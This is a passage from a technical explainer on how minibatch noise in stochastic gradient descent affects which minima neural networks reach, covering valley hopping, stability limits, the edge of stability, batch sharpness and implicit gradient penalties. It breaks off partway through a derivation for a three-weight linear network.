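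To test the power law, they trained a network with ten hidden neurons to tell even digits from odd ones, until the loss leveled off at about 0.035. They then changed the learning rate and timed how long the loss took to exceed various thresholds, averaging over 100 runs. The times followed a power law with roughly the predicted exponent. However, n was hard to measure, and they chose n = 9 because it matched the data. The experiment also tests only how long the loss takes to rise, because a run whose loss exceeds a threshold may not have entered another valley.

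The last row of the table matters for networks that fit their training data perfectly. If minibatch noise dies out as the loss approaches zero, such a network must enter its final valley while its loss is still well above zero.

### Valley hopping early in training

In *Transient Learning Dynamics Drive Escape from Sharp Valleys in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this earlier phase. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, starting every run from the same initial weights. They varied the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 and the batch size from 10 to 1,000 (full-batch gradient descent), with 20 runs for each setting.

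The similarity of two trained networks was measured as the number of test images that both misclassified, divided by the number that at least one misclassified. If each network misclassifies 50 images and they share 40 of these, the similarity is 40/60, or 0.67. A pair with a similarity of 0.95 had almost no loss barrier between them, while a pair with 0.625 had a large one.

Stronger noise, from a larger learning rate or a smaller batch, produced solutions that were more varied and flatter, with flatness measured as one over the geometric mean of the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues. Some of the evidence for flatness comes from comparing only the flattest solution from each setting, and the flattest member of a more varied group would tend to be flatter even if the group's average were the same. But the full distributions at a learning rate of 0.05 also shifted toward flatter solutions as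 the batch size fell.

In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues tracked when SGD changed valleys. They trained a reference network with a learning rate of 0.05 and a batch size of 50, saving copies at successive times. They then trained each copy further with full-batch gradient descent at the same learning rate. Full-batch gradient descent has no minibatch noise, so each copy should descend into the valley that lay below SGD when the copy was saved. If SGD had stayed above one valley throughout, all the copies would have ended at the same solution.

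Copies from around step 20 ended in sharp valleys with high test loss, and later copies ended in progressively flatter valleys with lower test loss. Copies from after a certain point, which Yang and colleagues call the freezing time, all reached nearly the same solution. They date it by the similarity of the final solutions, and also by the first step at which the training loss falls below 0.1. The similarity is a more direct measure, because strong noise could keep the loss high without moving the run between valleys.

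The freezing time increased with η/B, even when measured as the number of steps times the learning rate, which corrects for the larger distance each step covers at a high learning rate. A later freezing time does not necessarily make training slower, since small batches allow more steps per pass through the data and large learning rates make each step longer.

During these early moves, the run is still descending a slope, and a small sideways step can change which valley lies below it. Unlike the particle in Kramers's problem, it does not have to climb out of a valley, because it has not yet settled in one. The experiment also relies on full-batch gradient descent staying in the valley where it starts, which a learning rate of 0.05 does not guarantee.

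### Why stronger noise can lead to flatter valleys

Yang and colleagues explain the result with a landscape of two weights. One weight, y, increases during training, and the other, x, runs across the landscape. At first there is a single valley. As y increases, the valley splits into a flatter one and a sharper one. Both become flatter as y increases further, while the barrier between them rises. Noise pushes the run back and forth across the barrier until it is too high to cross.

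Let f₁ and f₂ be the flatness of the two valleys, defined as 2 divided by the curvature across each valley, and let γ = f₁/f₂ be their ratio. Let S be the noise level, which is proportional to η/B. With noise that follows the curvature, the long-run probability of being in the flatter valley at a fixed y is

P(flatter) ≈ 1 / (1 + γ^(−1/2) × exp[−ΔL × (f₁ − f₂)/(2S)])

Suppose the flatter valley is twice as flat, so γ is 2, and the barrier height times the flatness difference, divided by twice the noise level, also equals 2. The second term in the denominator is then 0.71 × 0.135 = 0.096, and the probability of ending in the flatter valley is about 91%. For uniform noise, Yang and colleagues give γ/(1 + γ), or 67%. They count every arrival at the top of the barrier as a successful crossing. Weighting the valleys by their widths, as in a thermal system, gives odds of √2 to 1, or 59%.

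At a fixed y, weaker noise makes the preference stronger. Halving S doubles the exponent and raises the probability from 91% to 99%, while doubling S lowers it to 79%. This seems to contradict the experiments, in which stronger noise led to flatter valleys.

The explanation is that the value of y when the choice becomes final depends on the noise level. With weak noise, the run stops crossing the barrier early in training, when the two valleys are still similar. With strong noise, it keeps crossing until the barrier is higher and the difference in flatness is larger. Both changes increase the exponent, and in this model they outweigh the direct effect of the noise. Yang and colleagues estimate that the final odds of ending in the flatter valley grow as S^((γ − 1)/2). If γ is 2, doubling the noise level multiplies the odds by 1.4, which would raise a probability of 91% to about 94%. The estimate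 holds only over a limited range of noise levels, and it treats several slowly changing quantities as constant.

Xie and colleagues' escape times involve the same tradeoff. In the example with curvatures of 10 and 20, doubling the batch size raises the ratio between the two escape times from 150 to 22,000. It also makes both escapes so slow that a real training run would probably end before either happened.

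If this account is right, developers influence which valley training settles in by deciding how soon to lower the learning rate. Yang and colleagues suggest planning learning-rate and batch-size schedules with this in mind, as well as convergence of the loss. In their model, training favors flat valleys even though sharp ones also remain stable at the learning rate in use.

### Branching runs with different noise

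Another way to find out when the choice becomes final is to train two copies of a partly trained network with different noise. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained image classifiers partway, made two copies of each, and finished training the copies with different data orders and augmentations. They tested for a barrier by measuring the error rate at 30 points on the straight line between the two sets of final weights.

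Two networks are linearly mode connected if the error does not rise along this line. In practice, Frankle and colleagues allowed a rise of up to 2 percentage points above the average of the two ends. They varied the time of the split to find when the copies began to meet this standard:

| Network | Training images | Share of training after which copies stay connected |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST digits | 0% |
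| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, small photos in 10 classes | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet, photos in 1,000 classes | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

For every network except LeNet, when the copies split at the start of training, the error between them rose to the level of random guessing, even though their initial weights were identical. Copies that split later have less time to drift apart, so Frankle and colleagues tested whether this explained the pattern in the CIFAR-10 networks. They trained the late copies for the full number of steps after the split and restarted the learning-rate schedule, and the results barely changed.

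The percentages refer to errors on test images. On training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any of the times tested. Stability is also a weaker condition than ending at the same weights or computing the same function.

Averaging the weights of two networks gives a good network only if there is no barrier between them. This condition also matters for pruning, which removes most of a network's weights. According to *Model Merging* (2026), the sparsest subnetworks that a standard pruning method finds can reach full accuracy only when the full network is stable to SGD noise.

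The result for LeNet seems to conflict with the many valleys that Yang and colleagues found on the same type of images, but the experiments differed. Yang and colleagues used only 1,000 training images and plain SGD over a wide range of noise levels, and their low-noise runs did end at similar solutions. Frankle and colleagues trained LeNet with Adam at a single setting. They also looked for a rise in the error rate, while Yang and colleagues looked for a rise in the loss. The loss can rise without any change in the network's answers if the network becomes less confident in them.

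### Branching runs with a tiny perturbation

Different data orders keep pushing two copies of a network apart until training ends. Kwok and colleagues tested whether a single push would be enough to separate them. They copied a ResNet-20 partway through training on CIFAR-10, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and finished training both with the same data order, augmentation and arithmetic. Any later difference between the copies had to come from that change.

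At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a loss barrier between the final networks. The same perturbations had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training, about 125 steps into a run of 25,000. Halfway through, a change had to be about 10% as large as the initial weights to produce a barrier.

The barriers probably reflect real differences between the networks and not just a different order of neurons. When Kwok and colleagues rearranged the neurons of one network to match the other, the barriers did not shrink, though the researchers could not rule out that a better matching method would have lowered them.

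The direction of the change mattered little at the start. An extra step along a minibatch gradient and a random change to all the weights both produced high barriers, so Kwok and colleagues attribute the early sensitivity to the state of the network rather than the kind of perturbation. SGD noise is therefore one of many possible triggers for early divergence, and its special structure is not needed to explain the divergence. That structure could still explain why runs tend toward flat valleys, because the experiment shows only how easily a run changes its destination, not which destinations are more likely.

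Training settings affected the sensitivity even though both copies received the same noise. Larger batches and a longer warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises, made the final networks more similar, while Adam and weight decay made them less similar. A wider and shallower network was the most stable, but even with a longer warm-up, a perturbation at the start led to barriers between the two copies.

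### Larger networks and language models

Most of this evidence comes from small image classifiers, including Yang and colleagues' results for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. When the choice becomes final depends on the task. Frankle and colleagues found that it did so within the first 3% of training on CIFAR-10, but only after 16% to 20% on ImageNet. Either figure would be a poor guide to the timing in a language model.

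During pretraining, a language model's initial training on a large body of text, the loss stays well above zero because many different words can follow the same text. If noise scales with the loss, as Mori and colleagues argue, it never disappears as it does in a classifier that fits every example. A freezing time based on the training loss falling below 0.1 would also make no sense. Developers also usually train language models with AdamW or Muon, while the escape formulas describe plain SGD. Xie and colleagues cite a follow-up proof that SGD favors flat minima significantly more than Adam does.

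The closest direct evidence comes from fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model trains further on a narrower task. Kwok and colleagues started from versions of BERT, an early language model, saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. They perturbed copies during fine-tuning on five language tasks. As with images, larger and earlier perturbations produced higher barriers. But more pretraining did not always make fine-tuning more stable. On two tasks, including judging whether one text implies another, the model with the most pretraining had the highest barriers.

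Longer pretraining could also reduce stability when OLMo, a larger language model, was fine-tuned on math problems. Among the small image classifiers, copies whose weights ended farther apart also had higher barriers between them. The fine-tuned language models showed little or no such relationship, so the distance between two language models in weight space is a poor indication of whether they ended in the same valley.

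These experiments begin after pretraining, so they cannot show when during pretraining a language model settles on a valley. Testing that would require copying a model at several points in pretraining and finishing each copy with a different data order. Each early copy would need nearly as much compute as a full training run.

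## Which minima are stable at a given learning rate

SGD can escape a minimum by chance, when a run of noisy steps carries the weights over the surrounding barrier. It can also leave because its steps are too large for the curvature there. Any small displacement then grows from one step to the next, so training can't settle at that minimum, however high the barrier around it is.

### The limit for full-batch gradient descent

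In one dimension, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature, so gradient descent diverges once h exceeds 2/η. With many weights, the same rule applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so a minimum is stable only if the largest eigenvalue is below 2/η. In research on this limit, "sharpness" usually means that eigenvalue.

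In the landscape with two valleys, a minimum is stable at a learning rate of 0.1 only if its curvature is below 20. The wide valley, with curvature 1, is stable. In the narrow valley, with curvature 25, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by −1.5, so a run that starts 0.01 from the bottom is in the wide valley after 11 or 12 steps, even without noise.

### The limit for SGD

With minibatches, the curvature changes from step to step. Suppose the network fits every training example exactly at the minimum, so that the gradient noise vanishes there. Each step then multiplies the distance by 1 − η × (curvature of the current minibatch loss). For the mean squared distance not to grow, the average of the squared factor must be at most 1:

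(1 − ηh)² + η²Γ ≤ 1

Here h is the mean curvature and Γ is its variance across minibatches. Two training examples, a batch size of one and a learning rate of 0.3 are enough to show what the second term does:

| Curvatures of the two examples | Mean curvature | Step factors | Average squared factor | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5 | −0.5 and −0.5 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 0 and 10 | 5 | 1 and −2 | 2.5 | No |

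Full-batch gradient descent depends only on the mean curvature, so it is stable at both minima for any learning rate below 0.4. For SGD, solving the inequality gives η ≤ 2h/(h² + Γ), which is 0.4 for the first minimum but only 0.2 for the second. Larger batches reduce Γ. If each batch consists of four independent draws, Γ falls from 25 to 6.25, the average squared factor at η = 0.3 is 0.81, and the second minimum is stable at that learning rate.

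If the network does not fit every example, each step also adds random noise to the weights. This noise spreads the weights out but does not change the stability limit. The stationary variance that Ignashin and colleagues derived becomes infinite at that limit.

Mean squared distance is a strict criterion because rare, very large distances can dominate it. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with curvatures 1 and 3 and a learning rate of 1. Each step multiplies the distance by either 0 or −2, with equal probability. The mean square doubles at every step, yet almost every run soon draws a 0 and lands exactly on the minimum. In the example with curvatures 0 and 10, however, half the steps leave the distance unchanged and half double it, so typical runs diverge along with the mean square.

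### What the stability theorems prove

Wu, Ma and E (2018) developed this analysis in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*. Neither term on the left of the inequality can exceed 1, so a minimum can be stable only if its sharpness is at most 2/η and its non-uniformity (the standard deviation of the curvature across examples) is at most about √B/η. The second bound assumes that the training set is much larger than a batch. Because of the limit on non-uniformity, SGD can leave a minimum where gradient descent would stay, if the curvature there comes from a few examples.

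Wu, Wang and Su (2022) went on to bound the whole Hessian in *The alignment property of SGD noise*. Their measure of sharpness is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The argument needs noise that follows both the curvature and the loss, like the covariance (2L/B) × H that Mori and colleagues derived. Noise of that form alone brings the expected loss after one step to at least η²L/B times the squared Frobenius norm. If this is more than L, the loss must grow, so a stable minimum satisfies

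Frobenius norm of H ≤ √B/η

up to a constant that measures how closely the noise follows the curvature. The number of weights does not appear in the bound. For example, a minimum with 100 directions of curvature 2 has a Frobenius norm of 20. At a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent tolerates curvatures up to 20 and is nowhere near its limit. SGD with a batch size of one tolerates a norm of only 10, so it leaves.

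The theorem applies to squared error. Wu, Wang and Su prove the required alignment for linear networks and for random-feature models, in which only the last layer is trained. For other networks, they rely on measurements.

Both theorems rule out some minima, but they do not determine which of the remaining ones SGD reaches, because noise can still affect SGD differently at different stable minima. They also describe behavior very close to a minimum, and do not explain why training would approach the sharpness limit. For example, if networks ended training at a sharpness of 10, a limit of 200 would have no effect.

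### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

In practice, many training runs reach the limit. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) documented this for full-batch training in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. Sharpness rose steadily as the networks trained, which they named progressive sharpening, until it reached 2/η. It then hovered at or just above that value, while the loss rose on some steps but fell over longer periods. They called this regime the edge of stability.

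At the edge of stability, the learning rate determines the sharpness of the solution as well as limiting it. A learning rate of 0.01 gives a sharpness of about 200, and 0.005 gives about 400. Lowering the learning rate partway through training makes sharpness start rising again toward the new, higher limit.

A purely quadratic loss cannot behave like this. Its curvature never changes, so a run that crossed the limit would diverge. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023) explained what happens instead in *Self-Stabilization*. Let x be the displacement along the sharpest direction and y the amount by which sharpness exceeds 2/η. The cycle has four stages:

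1. Steps that lower the loss also lead into sharper regions. Sharpness rises by ηα per step, where α is the rate of progressive sharpening.
2. Once y is positive, each step multiplies x by −(1 + ηy). With η = 0.01 and a sharpness of 202, the factor is −1.02, so the weights bounce from one side of the valley to the other and the swing doubles every 35 steps.
3. Bouncing at distance x costs extra loss of about half the sharpness times x². Moving to a place with lower sharpness reduces this cost, so the gradient now points that way. It lowers sharpness by ηβx²/2 per step, where β measures how quickly sharpness changes as the weights move in directions other than the sharpest one.
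4. When the swing is large enough, this effect outweighs progressive sharpening. Sharpness drops below 2/η, the swing dies down, and the cycle starts again.

The net change in sharpness per step is η(α − βx²/2), which is zero when x² equals 2α/β. Damian and colleagues prove that, for a limited number of steps, gradient descent stays close to a path that decreases the loss while keeping sharpness at or below 2/η. They assume, among other things, that only one direction is unstable at a time.

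The proof assumes progressive sharpening. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, 2026) cites a derivation for two-layer linear networks, but nobody has a general explanation of why lower loss tends to come with higher curvature.

### Batch sharpness

With minibatches, sharpness usually levels off well below 2/η, and smaller batches give lower levels. This could mean that SGD isn't at an edge at all. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, argue that it is, and that the full-batch Hessian is the wrong place to look. A step follows the gradient of one minibatch, so what matters is the curvature of that minibatch's loss along its own gradient. In a version revised in 2025, they define batch sharpness as

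average of (g · Hg) / average of |g|²

where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the same minibatch, and the averages run over all possible minibatches. In the example with curvatures 0 and 10, the flat example has no gradient and contributes nothing. Batch sharpness is therefore 10, while full-batch sharpness is 5. At a learning rate of 0.3, the limit of 6.7 lies between them, and SGD is unstable.

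The experiments used fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained with squared error, mostly on 8,000 images from CIFAR-10. Regardless of the batch size, batch sharpness rose and then settled around 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Full-batch sharpness stopped rising at the same time but at a lower level.

A plateau at 2/η is, by itself, weak evidence that curvature is limiting SGD. Andreyev and Beneventano show that a closely related ratio, which uses the full-batch Hessian and divides by the squared full gradient, is about 2/η whenever SGD jitters steadily, even where the curvature is too low to be the limit. To distinguish the two cases, they changed the settings in the middle of training. Slightly larger steps should drive the weights out of the region if curvature is the limit, but should only widen the oscillation a little if it is just jitter.

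Once batch sharpness had reached 2/η, raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch caused a sudden spike in the loss, after which batch sharpness settled at the limit again. The same changes earlier in training caused no such spike. Shrinking the batch is the more informative test because it leaves the full-batch landscape unchanged, so full-batch sharpness can't explain the resulting spike.

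Andreyev and Beneventano also prove that on a quadratic approximation, the mean squared minibatch gradient grows exponentially if batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than a margin proportional to η. A smaller excess may not cause divergence. For example, with minibatch curvatures of 1 and 3 and a learning rate of 0.74, batch sharpness is 2.8 and 2/η is about 2.7, but the mean squared distance from the minimum still shrinks by 22% per step.

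No simple rule gives full-batch sharpness from batch sharpness. In these experiments, the gap between full-batch sharpness and 2/η did not follow a power law in the batch size, and it depended on the history of the run. When the experimenters lowered the learning rate partway through training, full-batch sharpness rose, but it ended lower than in a run that used the smaller learning rate from the start.

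Momentum lowers the sharpness limit for small batches and raises it for large ones. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues found in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) that batch sharpness settles near 2(1 − m)/η for small batches and 2(1 + m)/η for large ones, where m is the decay factor. With m = 0.9, these are 0.2/η and 3.8/η, a 19-fold difference. In full-batch training, momentum damps side-to-side bouncing and so permits more curvature. With small batches, it acts like a learning rate 1/(1 − m) times larger, which amplifies the noise. Much ordinary training on CIFAR-10 falls between the two regimes. The evidence again comes from small image classifiers, and there is no direct proof that batch sharpness sets the limit with momentum.

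### The sharpness gap

Liao and colleagues set out to explain why full-batch sharpness settles below 2/η. They add gradient noise to the self-stabilization cycle. With noise of variance σ² along the sharpest direction, the mean squared swing changes at each step according to

new average of x² = (1 + ηy)² × (average of x²) + η²σ²

To stop sharpness from rising, the swing must still average x² = 2α/β. Noise now supplies part of that swing, so the bouncing no longer has to sustain itself. The factor 1 + ηy has to be slightly less than 1, which makes y negative. Solving for y, and dropping a very small term, gives

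sharpness ≈ 2/η − ηβσ²/(4α)

The second term is the sharpness gap. It grows with the noise σ² and with β, the strength of the effect that pushes sharpness down. It shrinks as α grows, because faster progressive sharpening requires a larger swing, and the noise makes up a smaller share of it. Quadrupling the batch size cuts the noise variance to a quarter, so the gap should also shrink to a quarter if α and β stay the same.

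The main test used a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, trained with squared error on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The learning rate η was 0.01, so 2/η was 200. Full-batch training settled at a sharpness of 207.8, while SGD settled at 207.4 with a batch size of 1,000 and at 190.8 with a batch size of 50. Batch size had a much larger effect in a convolutional network, where sharpness was about 131 with a batch size of 50 and 202 with the full batch.

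| What the theory leads one to expect | What Liao and colleagues measured |
|---|---|
| The gap falls with batch size as B^−1 | B^−1.27 |
| The noise variance falls as B^−1 | B^−1.21 |
| The gap grows in proportion to η, if α, β and σ² stay fixed | It fell, as η^−0.47 |
| α is positive | Often negative at the weights SGD visited |
| Batch sharpness is near 200 and above full-batch sharpness | 183 at a batch size of 100, with full-batch sharpness near 200 |

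The first two rows support the formula better than they may seem to, because the gap and the measured noise fall at nearly the same rate, as they should if noise causes the gap. Part of the steepness comes from drawing batches without replacement, which reduces the noise further when a batch is a large share of the data. But by a rough calculation, this would steepen the exponent only to about −1.07.

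α and β change with the learning rate, so the third row doesn't refute the formula. But this also means the formula can't predict even the direction of the effect unless someone measures α and β, and the measurement of α failed. The theory defines α along a smooth reference path, while the experimenters measured it at weights bouncing around that path. A negative α would turn the gap into an excess. Without a usable α, they could test how the gap changes with batch size but not how large it should be, and they rescaled the predicted curve to match the data at a batch size of 50.

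They also measured the gap from the full-batch result of 207.8, because full-batch training settles slightly above 2/η. The formula uses the gap from 2/η, which is 200 here, and there is no such gap at a batch size of 1,000.

The low batch sharpness in the last row is hard to reconcile with Andreyev and Beneventano's account, perhaps partly because the definitions differ. Liao and colleagues weighted every minibatch equally, whereas Andreyev and Beneventano's 2025 definition gives more weight to minibatches with large gradients.

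The formula may also leave out the main cause of SGD's lower sharpness, which could be the variation in curvature between minibatches. It predicts that any noise along the sharpest direction lowers sharpness, even if every minibatch has the same curvature. Andreyev and Beneventano tested something close to this by adding Gaussian noise to full-batch gradient descent. Neither noise of equal strength in all directions nor noise matched to the diagonal of SGD's covariance reproduced the low plateau. Randomly reweighting the training examples did, and this also varies the curvature from step to step. Both effects could be real, with the effect of additive noise too weak to show up in those runs.

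Neither account applies when training never reaches the edge. When Liao and colleagues trained the convolutional network with cross-entropy instead of squared error, sharpness peaked at around 95, well below the edge at 200, and then fell to about 15. Batch size made no meaningful difference. The network soon fitted its small training set almost perfectly, and the curvature of cross-entropy shrinks as predictions become confident.

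### Adam and language models

Because Adam rescales each weight's step, its stability depends on the curvature after the same rescaling. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen et al., 2022) calls the largest eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian the preconditioned sharpness. With Adam's usual momentum setting of 0.9, the full-batch stability limit on this quantity is 38/η. Ordinary sharpness has no fixed limit under Adam, and *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that it can keep rising while Adam holds the preconditioned sharpness steady. A run at Adam's stability limit therefore may not be in a region that is flat by the usual measures.

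The stability limit for Adam with minibatches is still unknown. In *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026), the preconditioned sharpness of an image classifier trained with batches of 1,000 stayed at only 16% to 27% of 38/η, while a preconditioned form of batch sharpness leveled off at 3/η to 4/η. If the momentum results carried over to Adam, that level would lie between the small-batch value of 2/η and the large-batch value of 38/η, much closer to the small-batch value. The experiments do not establish that this level is a stability limit.

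Meterez and colleagues looked for the edge of stability in a language model with 150 million weights, trained with Adam on 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). At several points in training, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation and froze Adam's rescaling. They then continued training on the approximation, with the learning rate and batch size each multiplied by factors from 1/4 to 4. They used ten data orders per setting and counted how many runs diverged.

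The actual settings were mostly within a factor of two of the boundary. Some runs diverged at the original learning rate, but none did at half of it. With batches of 1 or 64 text sequences, stability depended mainly on the ratio η/B, so a larger batch could offset a larger learning rate. With 1,024 sequences, only the learning rate mattered. This fits a theorem by Mulayoff and Michaeli (2024), which shows that SGD on a quadratic is stable only if η and η/B are each below a limit.

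Some runs were stable at their original settings but unstable when both the learning rate and the batch size were halved. The mean-square criterion rules this out, because halving both lowers η and leaves η/B the same. Meterez and colleagues suggest that training sometimes continues where the mean square would diverge but typical runs stay bounded, as in their example with step factors of 0 and −2. They also had to exclude the most extreme 1% of sequences, because rare words otherwise made almost every setting diverge when Adam's rescaling was frozen.

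*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) estimates the largest stable learning rate at checkpoints during pretraining and compares it with the learning rate in use. Training moved closer to the edge of stability as batch size increased. Runs with very large learning rates went well beyond the estimated limit and finished with a higher loss. Tests of this kind may make small-batch training look more stable than it is. According to Meterez and colleagues, a test that lasts a fixed number of steps covers very little text when batches are small, so it can miss an instability that builds up slowly.

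Language models rarely train at a constant learning rate. In the 150-million-weight model, when the learning rate decayed toward the end of training, the stability limit on curvature rose, the run left the edge of stability, and the curvature began to grow again. The sharpness of the finished model therefore depends on both the peak learning rate and how the rate decays.

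## How noise chooses among equally good minima

The stability limits rule out minima that are too sharp for the learning rate, but they usually leave many others with the same training loss. In a network with more weights than it needs to fit the data, these minima typically form a continuous surface. If the network has one output and D weights, fitting N training examples exactly imposes N equations on the weights, so when D is larger than N, the surface typically has D − N dimensions. In the small network with the loss ½(aw − 1)², one equation on two weights leaves the curve aw = 1.

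The full gradient is zero everywhere on such a surface, so full-batch gradient descent stops wherever it first arrives. Minibatch noise can keep the weights moving. In the two-weight network with noisy labels, for example, the weights drift along the floor of the valley until they are equal in size. They cross no barrier, so the drift does not depend on a rare escape. It is slow because the noise averages to zero, leaving only an effect of order η².

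### The implicit gradient penalty

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated this second-order effect for ordinary minibatch training. An epoch, or pass through the data, with only two minibatches is enough to show how it arises. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the two minibatches at the starting point, and H₁ and H₂ their Hessians. The first step moves the weights by −ηg₁. By the time SGD uses the second minibatch, its gradient has changed from g₂ to about g₂ − ηH₂g₁, so the total movement is

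−η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁

In the opposite order, the last term is η²H₁g₂. The average of the two terms is η²/2 times the gradient of the dot product g₁ · g₂.

The comparison is with gradient flow, which descends the full loss in infinitely small steps. Over the same total time of 2η, gradient flow moves the weights by −η(g₁ + g₂) plus η² times the gradient of |g|², where g is the average of g₁ and g₂. Expanding |g|² and subtracting leaves the difference between SGD's average movement and gradient flow:

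−(η²/4) × gradient of (|g₁|² + |g₂|²)

Gradient flow would make the same extra movement if the loss contained an extra term. For any number of minibatches, SGD on average follows gradient flow on

L(θ) + (η/4) × average of |minibatch gradient|²

The average squared minibatch gradient equals the squared full gradient plus the variance of the gradient noise. At a minimum, the full gradient is zero, so only the noise contributes. If the batches are much smaller than the data set, the penalty there is (η/4B) × trace(C), where C is the noise covariance for single examples. Among minima with equal loss, SGD therefore drifts toward those with weaker gradient noise, while full-batch gradient descent does not. The strength of the drift is set by η/B.

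Plain SGD also does not distinguish among minima that fit every example exactly, because each example's gradient is zero at all of them and so the penalty is zero too. The penalty can still influence which of these minima a run approaches, because the gradients are not yet zero on the way there.

The calculation describes the average over data orders, not the spread between runs. It also requires the learning rate times the number of steps per epoch to be small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. In their main experiment, on CIFAR-10, an epoch had about 1,560 steps and the best learning rate was 1/64. The product is about 24, so the terms the calculation neglects could easily matter.

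The penalty nonetheless did well in that experiment. The researchers trained a residual network with a learning rate of 1/512, which is too small to produce much of the penalty by itself, and added the penalty to the loss explicitly. The penalty worked best at a strength of 1/64, which was also the best learning rate without it, and it recovered most of the test accuracy that small learning rates otherwise lost. This shows that the penalty can reproduce the benefit of a large learning rate, but not that the two procedures end at the same weights.

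They also tested whether SGD's temperature could explain the benefit instead. Their modified SGD took n small steps on each minibatch before moving to the next, with a learning rate of η/n. To first order, this produces the same movement and noise as one step of size η, so the continuous-time equation predicts little change. But the penalty shrinks by a factor of n. In a larger residual network trained for 400 epochs, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% with one step per minibatch to 88.8% with 16. The comparison is imperfect because the largest stable learning rate also changes with n, but a temperature that depends only on η/B cannot account for the drop.

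### Label noise and flat minima

The penalty has a simple form when the noise comes from the labels. In label-noise SGD, the training software adds a fresh random error to the correct answer each time it uses an example. Let the error have variance σ², and let the network have a single output f and a loss of half the squared error. At a perfect fit to the clean labels, the gradient on one example is the random error times ∇f, the gradient of the output. The variance of that gradient is σ²|∇f|². The trace of the Hessian at the same point is the average of |∇f|² over the examples, so trace(C) equals σ² × trace(H) and the penalty is

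(ησ²/4B) × trace(H)

In this setting, weaker gradient noise and lower sharpness (trace) are the same thing.

*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) proves a local version of this result for networks of any depth. A perfect fit attracts label-noise SGD only if no nearby perfect fit has a lower average |∇f|². The proof follows the weights only over distances so short that the network's predictions would barely change. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) extends the result to long distances. It proves that label-noise SGD, started near a perfect fit, comes close to a point where the loss plus the penalty is approximately stationary. The number of steps needed grows only polynomially with the closeness required. The point it approaches need not be the flattest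 solution, since a penalty can have many stationary points.

In their argument, label noise makes the weights jitter across the valley while they move along it. The noise variance in each direction is proportional to the curvature, so for a small learning rate the formula for V gives the same jitter variance, ησ²/(2B), in every curved direction. Jitter with variance V in a direction with curvature h raises the average loss by ½hV. This increase is smaller where the valley is wider, so the average gradient pushes the weights toward wider parts of the valley. Adding up ½hV over all directions gives (ησ²/4B) × trace(H), which is the penalty above.

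At larger learning rates, the jitter is wider in sharp directions. The contribution of an eigenvalue h, which is h/4 for small learning rates, becomes

−(1/(2η)) × log(1 − ηh/2)

With η = 0.1, ten directions of curvature 1 contribute 2.6 in total, while a single direction of curvature 10 contributes 3.5, although the trace is 10 in both cases. A direction's contribution goes to infinity as its curvature h approaches 2/η. The proof applies only when the curvature stays a fixed margin below that limit.

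Blanc and colleagues found that the drift changed the functions computed by small networks trained to fit a curve through 12 points. Without label noise, networks started from different random weights fitted every point but produced different curves between them. Adding label noise led to simple curves that were close to straight between neighboring points where the data allowed it. The networks fitted the points quickly, but the curves became simpler much later. This simplification takes time proportional to 1/η², so halving the learning rate η makes it take four times as long.

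They also tried to reconstruct a 100-by-100 matrix from 2,500 measurements. The matrix had rank 5, meaning that only five of its rows were linearly independent. Training error soon reached zero with or without label noise, but the error on new measurements reached zero only when label noise was used.

The effect disappears if only the last layer is trainable. The output is then linear in the trainable weights, so ∇f, and therefore the penalty, is the same at every solution.

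Ordinary training adds no random errors to the labels, so the drift stops once the network fits the data perfectly. But Blanc and colleagues point out that label noise with two possible values amounts to ordinary SGD on a data set with two copies of each example, one labeled too high and the other too low, which no network can fit at once. They suggest that ordinary SGD might behave similarly on any data that are hard enough to fit, though they do not prove it. The implicit gradient penalty is consistent with this, since the gradient noise stays above zero when the network can't fit every example.

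### When weaker noise means a sharper minimum

When a network has several outputs and some labels are noisier than others, gradient noise and sharpness can favor different minima. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) derived this result in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by a series of weight matrices. They call the average squared gradient at a minimum the gradient fluctuation. They assume that SGD minimizes the loss plus the implicit gradient penalty, and solve for the minima exactly in the limit of a small learning rate. They list Li, Wang and Arora's *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2022) among earlier proofs that label noise leads SGD to minima with weaker gradient noise. All of that earlier work concerns networks with one output, where noise can't differ between outputs.

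The difference already appears in a network with three weights. It has one input x with variance 1, a hidden weight v, and output weights u₁ and u₂, so its outputs are u₁vx and u₂vx. The correct answers are x and 0, plus label noise with variances s₁ and s₂. Every solution has u₁ = 1/v and u₂ = 0. Writing q for v², one finds

sharpness (trace) = 1/q + 2q

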